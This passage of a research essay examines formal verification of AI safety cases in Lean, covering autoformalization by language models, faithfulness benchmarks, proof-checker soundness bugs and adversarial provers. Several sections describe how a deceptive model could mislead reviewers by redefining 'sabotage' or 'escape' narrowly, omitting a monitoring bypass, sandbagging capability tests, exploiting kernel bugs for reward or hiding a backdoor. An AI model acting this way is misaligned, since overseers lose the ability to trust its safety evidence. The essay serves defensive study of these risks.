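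Finding a case that meets the assumptions works as well as before, because it doesn't depend on what "safe" means. Checking expected consequences becomes the most useful test, because people who can't define safety may still agree that a system likely to kill someone tomorrow is not safe. The inability argument fails such a test. The premise `enough` gives a condition for a system to be acceptable, but no premise makes any system unacceptable, so all the premises remain true even if `Acceptable` applies to every system. Adding a condition that makes some systems unacceptable would let reviewers check whether a realistic case meets all the premises together.

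Comparing two independent formalizations of the same claim is useful, although neither can serve as the standard. Suppose one team defines a safe system as one that injures nobody during the year, and another defines it as one with at most a one-in-a-million chance of injuring somebody. A model finder can produce a system that has a 10% chance of injuring somebody but happens to injure nobody that year. This system is safe by the first definition and unsafe by the second, so whoever wrote the safety case has to decide which definition they meant before anyone can judge whether their evidence supports the claim.

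## Formalization by language models

Formalizing a long proof used to take specialists months or years. Language models now do much of this work in mathematics, and developers could use them on safety cases too. But the models are much better at writing code that Lean accepts than at preserving the meaning of the prose they formalize.

### How the loop works

A formalization system combines a language model with software that runs the proof assistant on whatever the model writes. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIProver*, describe the usual procedure, which is roughly this:

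1. The model reads the prose and drafts definitions, a theorem and a proof.
2. Lean checks the file and returns its errors.
3. The model revises the file, often after searching Lean's library for results it can reuse.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until Lean accepts the file or the model gets stuck.

Suppose a model formalizes the inability argument and offers the test results alone as proof that deployment is acceptable. Lean returns an error like this:

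```
type mismatch
  results
has type
  ∀ h, Listed h → ¬ Passed tested h
but is expected to have type
  Acceptable deployed
```

A careful formalizer would see that the argument needs bridge premises and would add them. But the model could also get rid of the error by replacing the five bridge premises with two definitions:

```
noncomputable def deployed : AISystem := tested

def Acceptable (x : AISystem) : Prop :=
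  ∀ h, Listed h → ¬ Passed x h

theorem conclusion : Acceptable deployed := results
```

The keyword `noncomputable` only tells Lean not to generate a runnable program. Here "deployed" is another name for the tested system, and "acceptable" means a system failed the listed tests, so the theorem just repeats the test results. Lean's list of axioms leaves out definitions, so it shows no bridge premise, and a reviewer who read only that list might think the argument didn't need one.

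### The incentive to change the statement

Bastounis and colleagues warn that, when formalizing a text, an AI system can easily change its meaning to make the code compile. The danger is smaller if people have already written the theorem in Lean and the model only has to prove it. A safety case usually has no formal statement to start from, so the model writes both the statement and the proof.

Training can make this worse because, according to Jana and colleagues, most formalization models learn from Lean's yes-or-no result, which rewards a proof of the wrong theorem as much as a proof of the right one. They trained their own model, AIProver, with a reward that gives 0.30 out of 1 to a finished proof of the wrong theorem, 0.50 to an unfinished proof of the right theorem, and at least 0.90 to a finished proof of the right theorem. Their software checks whether a theorem is the right one by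 trying to prove in Lean that it is equivalent to a reference version. A new safety argument has no reference version, so developers would have to train on the few arguments that experts have already formalized.

Models also change arguments by improving them. Scientific American reports that systems built by the company Math, Inc. can detect and correct minor errors in papers. Mathematicians will usually welcome a correction if the system tells them about it. An auditor of a safety case is looking for exactly these errors, and a silent correction would hide them.

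### What formalization costs

In Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, a mathematician at the CNRS and Sorbonne University describes several projects that he and his collaborators finished within two or three weeks:

| Material | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| The Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on fluid flow | About 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Two other theorems about the Navier–Stokes equations | About 48 hours | 208,000 |
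| A 145-page paper on diffusion | About 36 hours | 270,000 |
| A paper on nearly symmetric fluid flows | 1 to 2 days | 87,000 |

Armstrong uses several $200 subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT. One AI agent directs up to twelve others. It maps which statements depend on which, and the most important statements are "frozen" in Lean so that no agent can change them. A cheap model writes much of the code and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models correct the rest.

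The formalization of the diffusion paper averaged about 7,500 lines an hour, far more than anyone could read, so people have to concentrate on the frozen statements. Freezing a statement stops an agent from weakening it when the proof is hard, but doesn't correct a statement that was already wrong. Armstrong, who co-wrote some of the papers, is well placed to notice such mistakes.

The formal version of the inability argument takes a few dozen lines, and even a long safety case would probably need far fewer lines than these projects did. Computing costs are therefore unlikely to deter developers. The main expense will be paying people who understand both the safety case and the notation.

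### How often the meaning survives

Jana and colleagues tested AIProver and 39 other systems on 771 theorems with no public Lean version. Of these, 700 come from the library of Mizar, another proof assistant, and 71 from a textbook on logic. For a theorem with a Mizar version, two language models act as judges, and each makes two comparisons:

- It compares the new Lean theorem with the Mizar one.
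- It translates the Lean theorem back into prose and compares the result with the original prose, without seeing the Mizar version.

The formalization counts as faithful only if it passes all four comparisons. Each system had four attempts at every theorem, and the table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively.

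| System | Lean accepts the file | The file is also faithful, with a complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| AIProver | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| AIProver with Claude Code | 100.0% | 79.8% |

For about half of the theorems, Claude Code produced something that Lean accepted but nothing that the judges considered faithful. Unfinished proofs do not explain this gap, because allowing them leaves the 41.9% unchanged. The model may have misunderstood the theorems, so the gap does not show that it was gaming the checker. Adding AIProver closed most of the gap, at about $1.55 per attempt.

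Armstrong's success is consistent with these figures. A project that runs a dozen agents for two days, with repeated audits, can fix many errors that remain after a few low-compute attempts. The models in the table are also no longer the strongest available.

The judges may make mistakes too. They could reject a correct formalization that looks unusual, or share a misunderstanding with the model that wrote the formalization. Jana and colleagues did not score whether the Lean proofs follow the original reasoning, because they know of no reliable way to check this.

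The test may also be easier than formalizing ordinary prose. A language model wrote the prose versions of the Mizar theorems from the formal text, with instructions to spell out the definitions and follow the structure of the proof. People who write safety cases have no formal text to work from and leave much more unsaid.

Other researchers have built tools to find unfaithful translations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, sort errors into 28 categories in three groups:

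- **Semantic errors** change the content, for example by confusing "every" with "some" or by assuming that a quantity reaches its limit.
- **Constraint errors** change the conditions under which a statement holds, for example by dropping a restriction on a variable.
- **Implementation errors** come from quirks of Lean, such as subtraction that stops at zero.

They trained a model to recognize these errors and tested it on 7,030 examples. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for telling faithful statements from unfaithful ones and 0.71 for naming the type of error. It located the error in 75% of cases and corrected it in 73%. But Claude Sonnet 4 had inserted the errors into correct formalizations, and a model may find such errors easier to spot than the ones that other models make by accident.

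The evidence is weaker for texts about what AI systems are allowed to do. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing limits on the actions of AI agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They report that language models usually get the syntax of a formal language right but often lose the meaning. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a language for planning problems had the correct meaning. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main claims, so further studies would probably produce quite different figures. The percentages are weak evidence of how well a current model would translate a safety case into Lean.

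### Checking explanations in ordinary language

In 2024 Xin Quan, Marco Valentino and colleagues used a similar loop to check short explanations in English. Their system, Explanation-Refiner, takes a premise, a conclusion and an explanation that is supposed to connect them. For example:

- **Premise:** A man is playing a violin in the street.
- **Conclusion:** A person is making music.
- **Explanation:** A violin is a musical instrument.

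A language model translates the sentences into Isabelle's logic and sketches a proof. If the proof fails, the system returns the failed step to the model, which rewrites the explanation. In this example, the model would have to add that men are people and that playing a musical instrument is making music.

The researchers tried this on explanations from three existing datasets. With GPT-4, the share that Isabelle could verify rose as follows:

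| Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (everyday scenes) | 36% | 84% |
| QASC (school science) | 12% | 55% |
| WorldTree (science questions with longer explanations) | 2% | 37% |

Good explanations can still produce low starting figures, because people leave out what their readers already know. Some of the failures may also be due to poor translation or to the prover missing a proof that exists.

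Logic-Explainer, an earlier system by the same group, checked ethical explanations with a simpler logic program instead of Isabelle. Its task was to explain which moral norm an action violates. For example, leaving a dog in a hot car violates a norm of care because it harms the dog. Repeated checking and revision raised the share of valid explanations from 22.9% to 65.1% on easier examples and from 10.3% to 55.2% on harder ones. They also removed most of the unnecessary sentences from the explanations.

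In both systems, the model may change the argument as well as the translation. The gains therefore show that a model can fill gaps in an argument, but not that its additions are true or that the original author would accept them. In an ethical argument, the norm is one of the premises, so someone who rejects it has no reason to accept the conclusion.

### Pensatura

*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a newer project that applies the idea to whole philosophical debates. The philosopher Graham Clay is developing the prototype with Caleb Ontiveros. Its AI agents look for sources, develop arguments and examine objections, and Lean checks the arguments that they formalize. Pensatura currently covers philosophical questions about AI research. Clay's example is an AI company deciding how much authority to give an AI system that helped design the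 tests used to assess it.

Pensatura records each argument as a set of premises, a conclusion and a separate claim about how the premises support the conclusion. People or agents can object to that claim as well as to the premises. It also keeps rival interpretations of a text and distinguishes an author's original argument from improved versions of it. This would help with a problem in Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's work on Lowe, where it was hard to tell which premises were Lowe's.

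Clay's published statements about accuracy mostly describe a goal, which is to produce answers good enough to challenge the best philosophers working on a question. Clay asks philosophers to help decide when such a system would count as a success. Until they agree on that, it is unclear what an accuracy score would measure. Researchers could already test a narrower skill by giving Pensatura published arguments and asking their authors whether its formal premises are the ones they meant. Pensatura produces about 2 billion tokens a day, far more than its developers could check themselves.

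### Google DeepMind's audit of mathematics papers

In December 2026, Google DeepMind released a large collection of mathematics and computer science papers that AI had translated into Lean. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) names Gemini 4 as one of the models responsible and cites an outside count of 27,939 papers. The release notice on Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* says that Lean's kernel has checked the proofs, but that people still need to check that the formal statements match the papers.

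When the AI could not prove a result, it sometimes looked for a counterexample. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 1,109 papers, or about 4%, were marked as having a refuted key result. In one paper on Bayesian learning, several theorems depend on the assumption that a loss function reaches its minimum. The AI gave an example in which the loss approaches 0 without reaching it, then added the missing condition and proved corrected versions of the theorems.

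Some other objections look more serious. In *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a reader's contribution to the Czech site Root.cz, miho describes a 2025 journal article on averages that are supposed to approach 1. The AI gave a counterexample in which their real part stays at one half. It repaired this error but reported several others that it could not fix. miho also mentions a conference paper that adds a rule to a proof system to make it more powerful. The AI objected that the new rule already follows from the old ones.

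Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,109 flagged papers contain a mistake. AI agents reviewed the formalizations, and 新智元 reports that, according to the records, nobody has contacted the authors. DeepMind warns that a discrepancy may come from an unstated assumption, a convention in the field or an error in translation. If mistranslation made a key result false in 2% of all the papers formalized, it would account for about 560 flags, or half the total.

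A mathematician can easily check a flag by comparing the counterexample with the paper. The absence of a flag is harder to interpret, because the AI may have corrected an error without reporting it, or formalized a weaker statement that happens to be true. Some proofs also depend on what DeepMind calls megatheorems, which are known results that nobody has yet proved in the library. The AI adds these as axioms and records them in each paper's file, so a mistake in the wording of one could affect every paper that uses it.

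### Could the same audit cover alignment papers?

Some alignment papers would need little adaptation. The theorems about power-seeking and debate use mathematical definitions, so an AI system could check them like other mathematics. It would also have a good chance of finding faults such as the contradiction in Li's reward-learning axiom, which is already written in Lean.

Most alignment arguments use words with no agreed definition. One example is the claim that an AI system which never states a falsehood does not deceive its users. The claim is trivially true if "deceive" means stating a falsehood, but false if it means deliberately causing false beliefs, because a system can mislead people with carefully chosen truths. An audit could therefore report the same sentence as proved or refuted, depending on which definition the language model used.

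The added axioms would also be more doubtful. A megatheorem is a published result that specialists accept. In an alignment paper, the corresponding axiom might be that training tends to produce systems with long-term goals, which is often the claim in dispute.

An audit of alignment papers could still be useful without labeling them right or wrong. It could list the premises each argument needs, look for contradictions, and describe any countermodel in plain English. Before publishing anything about an error, the auditors should ask the authors whether they meant to exclude the situation the countermodel describes.

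A sensible first step would be a trial in which researchers insert known errors into copies of alignment papers, mix them with the originals, and count the errors the AI finds and the false alarms it raises. They could also check whether the AI corrects any inserted errors without reporting them, which they could not tell from the number of flags alone.

### When the model formalizes its own safety case

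An AI developer's best formalizer may well be the model it wants to release. If that model writes the formal safety case, it helps decide which of its own behaviors count as "safe". Suppose the prose claims that the model will not sabotage its developer's research. The model could define sabotage as deleting or altering files, which would leave out withholding a good idea or giving subtly bad advice. The test results might then support a valid proof of a claim much weaker than the one in the prose.

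A dishonest model could mislead reviewers only by exploiting a bug in the checker, writing misleading definitions or premises, or leaving something out. Reviewers can read the definitions and premises in a short argument, but omissions are harder to notice. For example, a model that has found a way around the monitoring could leave it off the list of threats.

Even an honest model can write a misleading formalization. If training has given it a mistaken idea of harm, it may behave badly and also define harm in a way that excludes its own behavior. Some reasons to doubt the model are then also reasons to doubt its formalization. In the inability argument, for example, a model that deliberately fails capability tests makes the premise `revealing` false, and it would also have a reason to define "capable" narrowly. Its work on the safety case therefore adds no independent reason to trust the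 test results.

Developers can reduce the risk by dividing the work. People who understand the safety case could write the top claim and the main definitions before the model starts, and freeze them as Armstrong does. The model would then only search for proofs and report which premises are missing. A model from another company could formalize the same prose separately, and reviewers could check where the two versions differ. Models trained on similar data may still make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked independently.

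## How far the proof checker itself can be trusted

A dishonest AI model could also get a false conclusion past reviewers by exploiting a soundness bug, a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. Lean's developers had seen few such bugs before 2026, but that summer people working with AI models found several within two months.

### Why a small kernel seemed enough

A proof assistant is a large program, and most of it exists to help people write proofs. Mistakes in those parts do little harm if a small kernel checks everything they produce. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives this as the reason for keeping Lean's kernel separate. Users can also export a finished proof and check it with another program. The idea of a small kernel is about half a century old. Paulson (2026) recounts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Robin Milner designed the programming language ML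 so that the rest of a proof assistant could create theorems only through the kernel's rules.

There is also good reason to trust the rules themselves. Mathematicians usually work in a set theory called ZFC. Earlier research showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" (extremely large infinite sets) is consistent. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean that this extended set theory is contradictory too. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proved that the two systems also have the same theorems about numbers and sets of numbers.

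But a program can implement correct rules incorrectly. According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. To make Lean 4 faster, the developers added built-in arithmetic for large numbers and direct support for more complicated data types to the kernel. These features introduced some soundness bugs.

### What else has to work

A compiler turns the kernel's source code into machine code, and a faulty compiler could change what the kernel does. The kernel also relies on Lean's runtime, which manages memory, and on a library for arithmetic on large numbers. Since September 2026, Lean can no longer be built with older versions of one such library, because their bugs could occasionally make Lean accept something false. Some proofs also run a calculation in compiled code and add the answer as an axiom, which is fast but makes the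 proof depend on the compiler as well.

A proof checker's display can be wrong even when the kernel works correctly. In Lean's editor, blue check marks next to a theorem mean that the kernel has accepted its proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows these marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long. Ilunga found the cause, a bug in how the runtime handled text, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean 4.34 fixed the bug. A file can also give familiar notation a new meaning. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) used this to make Lean display "1 + 0 = 0" as a proved theorem, although the kernel had made no mistake.

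The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four increasingly strict checks:

| Check | What it catches | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks | Errors in the proof of this theorem | The display, the imported libraries and any added axioms |
| List of axioms | Added axioms and unfinished proofs that the theorem depends on | The honesty of whoever wrote the libraries |
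| Running the stored proofs through the kernel again | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | The stored files and the computer |
| Comparator with several kernels | Malicious code, and bugs that only some of the kernels have | The statement to be proved, the sandbox, Comparator itself and Lean's logic |

The sandbox in the last row is an isolated environment. It is needed because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, and that code could tamper with the computer doing the checking.

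### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, we get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the proof.

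The supposed Collatz proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel that made it possible to prove any statement. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that his team had a fix an hour later.

nanoda did not have the same bug. The version that accepted the proof was about a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developer had since fixed, and the proof exploited both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* therefore advises people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

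AI models helped to find other bugs that summer. Patrick Hulin discovered one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* describes the fix. After the Collatz proof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI examined the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found more bugs, all of which nanoda caught. OpenAI's internal models then found three more ways to prove a falsehood, two through the kernel and one through the runtime. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, which describes the fixes, nanoda also accepted the bogus proof in one case.

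All of these bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they are little reason to doubt proofs by people who were trying to get the mathematics right.

### More kernels, and verified ones

Carneiro lists three ways to prevent soundness bugs: testing, writing a second kernel independently, and proving a kernel correct. Lean's developers now do all three. The Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. Carneiro expects testing to help least, because soundness bugs tend to occur in situations the developers never considered.

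Paulson, who helped develop Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers add much. In July he wrote that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. nanoda has since rejected bogus proofs based on most of the bugs OpenAI found. But those proofs came from a deliberate search for bugs, so they don't show that a second checker has ever stopped a false proof someone was relying on.

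A second kernel also protects better against accidents than against attacks. An honest mistake gets through only if both kernels happen to wrongly accept the same proof. An attacker can look for one bug in each kernel and write a proof that exploits both, as the Collatz proof did.

Paulson prefers a smaller kernel than Lean's. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, whereas Isabelle and its relatives HOL Light and HOL4 construct such types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

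Since October 2026, Lean has included a command that exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox. Its strictest mode uses the official kernel and four others. One of these, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of its consistency. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of "False". De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

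The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The set theory used for the model is consistent.
- The official Lean kernel was right to accept the consistency proof.
- The formal statement of consistency correctly describes the program.
- Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly when con-leche runs.

To reduce the dependence on Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions. Kernels other than the official one can also check the consistency proof, so relying on it need not be circular. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

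No such guarantee can cover premises that the author of a safety case adds as axioms, since those may contradict each other. The author can instead make them assumptions of the theorem. The review argument from the beginning would then look like this:

```
theorem conclusion {AISystem : Type}
    {Passed Safe : AISystem → Prop} {a : AISystem}
    (p1 : ∀ x, Passed x → Safe x) (p2 : Passed a) :
    Safe a := p1 a p2
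```

This theorem depends on no axioms, so con-leche's guarantee applies to it. Reviewers would still need a model finder to check that `p1` and `p2` are consistent.

### When the author of the proof is an adversary

Thomas Hales led the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, in about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilization. According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), he worries that AI systems now help to inspect and repair the proof checker as well as write the proofs. He asks how anyone could show that an AI system that scanned Lean's kernel for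 bugs left no hidden flaw or backdoor.

Con-leche's consistency proof gives some reason to trust it. A backdoor that made con-leche accept a proof of "False" would contradict the theorem, so Claude could have hidden one only by misstating the theorem or by exploiting a fault in the official kernel, the compiler or the runtime. People can check the theorem's statement without reading the whole proof. The official kernel has no comparable proof, so repairs to it depend on human review and comparison with other kernels.

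Other critics argue that proof assistants were not built to resist adversaries, because their designers expected users who might make mistakes but wanted a correct proof. But if a developer rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, a model that finds a soundness bug can earn the reward on every problem, and training will reinforce its use of the bug. In his slides for *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, De Moura calls the kernel's soundness "essential for AI safety" and warns that such models "will exploit every shortcut". Lean's documentation classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious.

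Some people have proposed restricting metaprogramming, the writing of Lean code that generates other Lean code, because the Collatz exploit needed it. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could tamper with stored files or memory instead, so the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from.

Rute (2025) wrote in December 2025 that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look convincing. A year later, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. These reports are fairly reassuring about published proofs of famous conjectures, which experts examine closely, but they are weaker evidence about training, where a model may write huge numbers of proofs that nobody reads.

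### How much this matters for a safety case

The main argument of a safety case is usually short. The proof of the inability argument, for example, has five steps, so a reviewer can follow it on paper or repeat it in another system, as researchers did when they checked Gödel's argument in Isabelle, Coq and Lean. An exploit of the proof checker would also stand out in a file this short, because it would need code unrelated to the argument.

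If we are 95% confident in each bridge premise of the inability argument, its conclusion is at least 75% likely. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a kernel bug let through an invalid proof would lower this minimum to 74.9%. Halving the doubt about a single premise would raise the minimum by 2.5 percentage points, 25 times as much as removing all doubt about the kernel.

The kernel matters more when a safety case relies on a very long proof, such as one showing that the software confining an AI system is secure. Chaudhuri and colleagues rely on Lean's kernel to decide whether to accept millions of lines of AI-written proofs about the Signal protocol. Long proofs can be hard to recheck. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes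 of memory. At least one Lean project now exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current method of using external kernels doesn't scale to that size.

The risk is greatest if the AI system that wrote the proof is also the one that the software confines, because that system may benefit from a false result. In that case, the developer should treat the absence of an exploitable bug as a premise of the safety case and collect evidence for it. Several up-to-date kernels should check the exported proof on a computer that the confined system can't reach. The developer should also examine the sandbox, since Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes an extra safeguard against a vulnerability in the sandbox that Comparator uses.

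None of these precautions helps if the AI system also controls the definitions. The system could define "escape" too narrowly, and every kernel would still accept a correct proof based on that definition.
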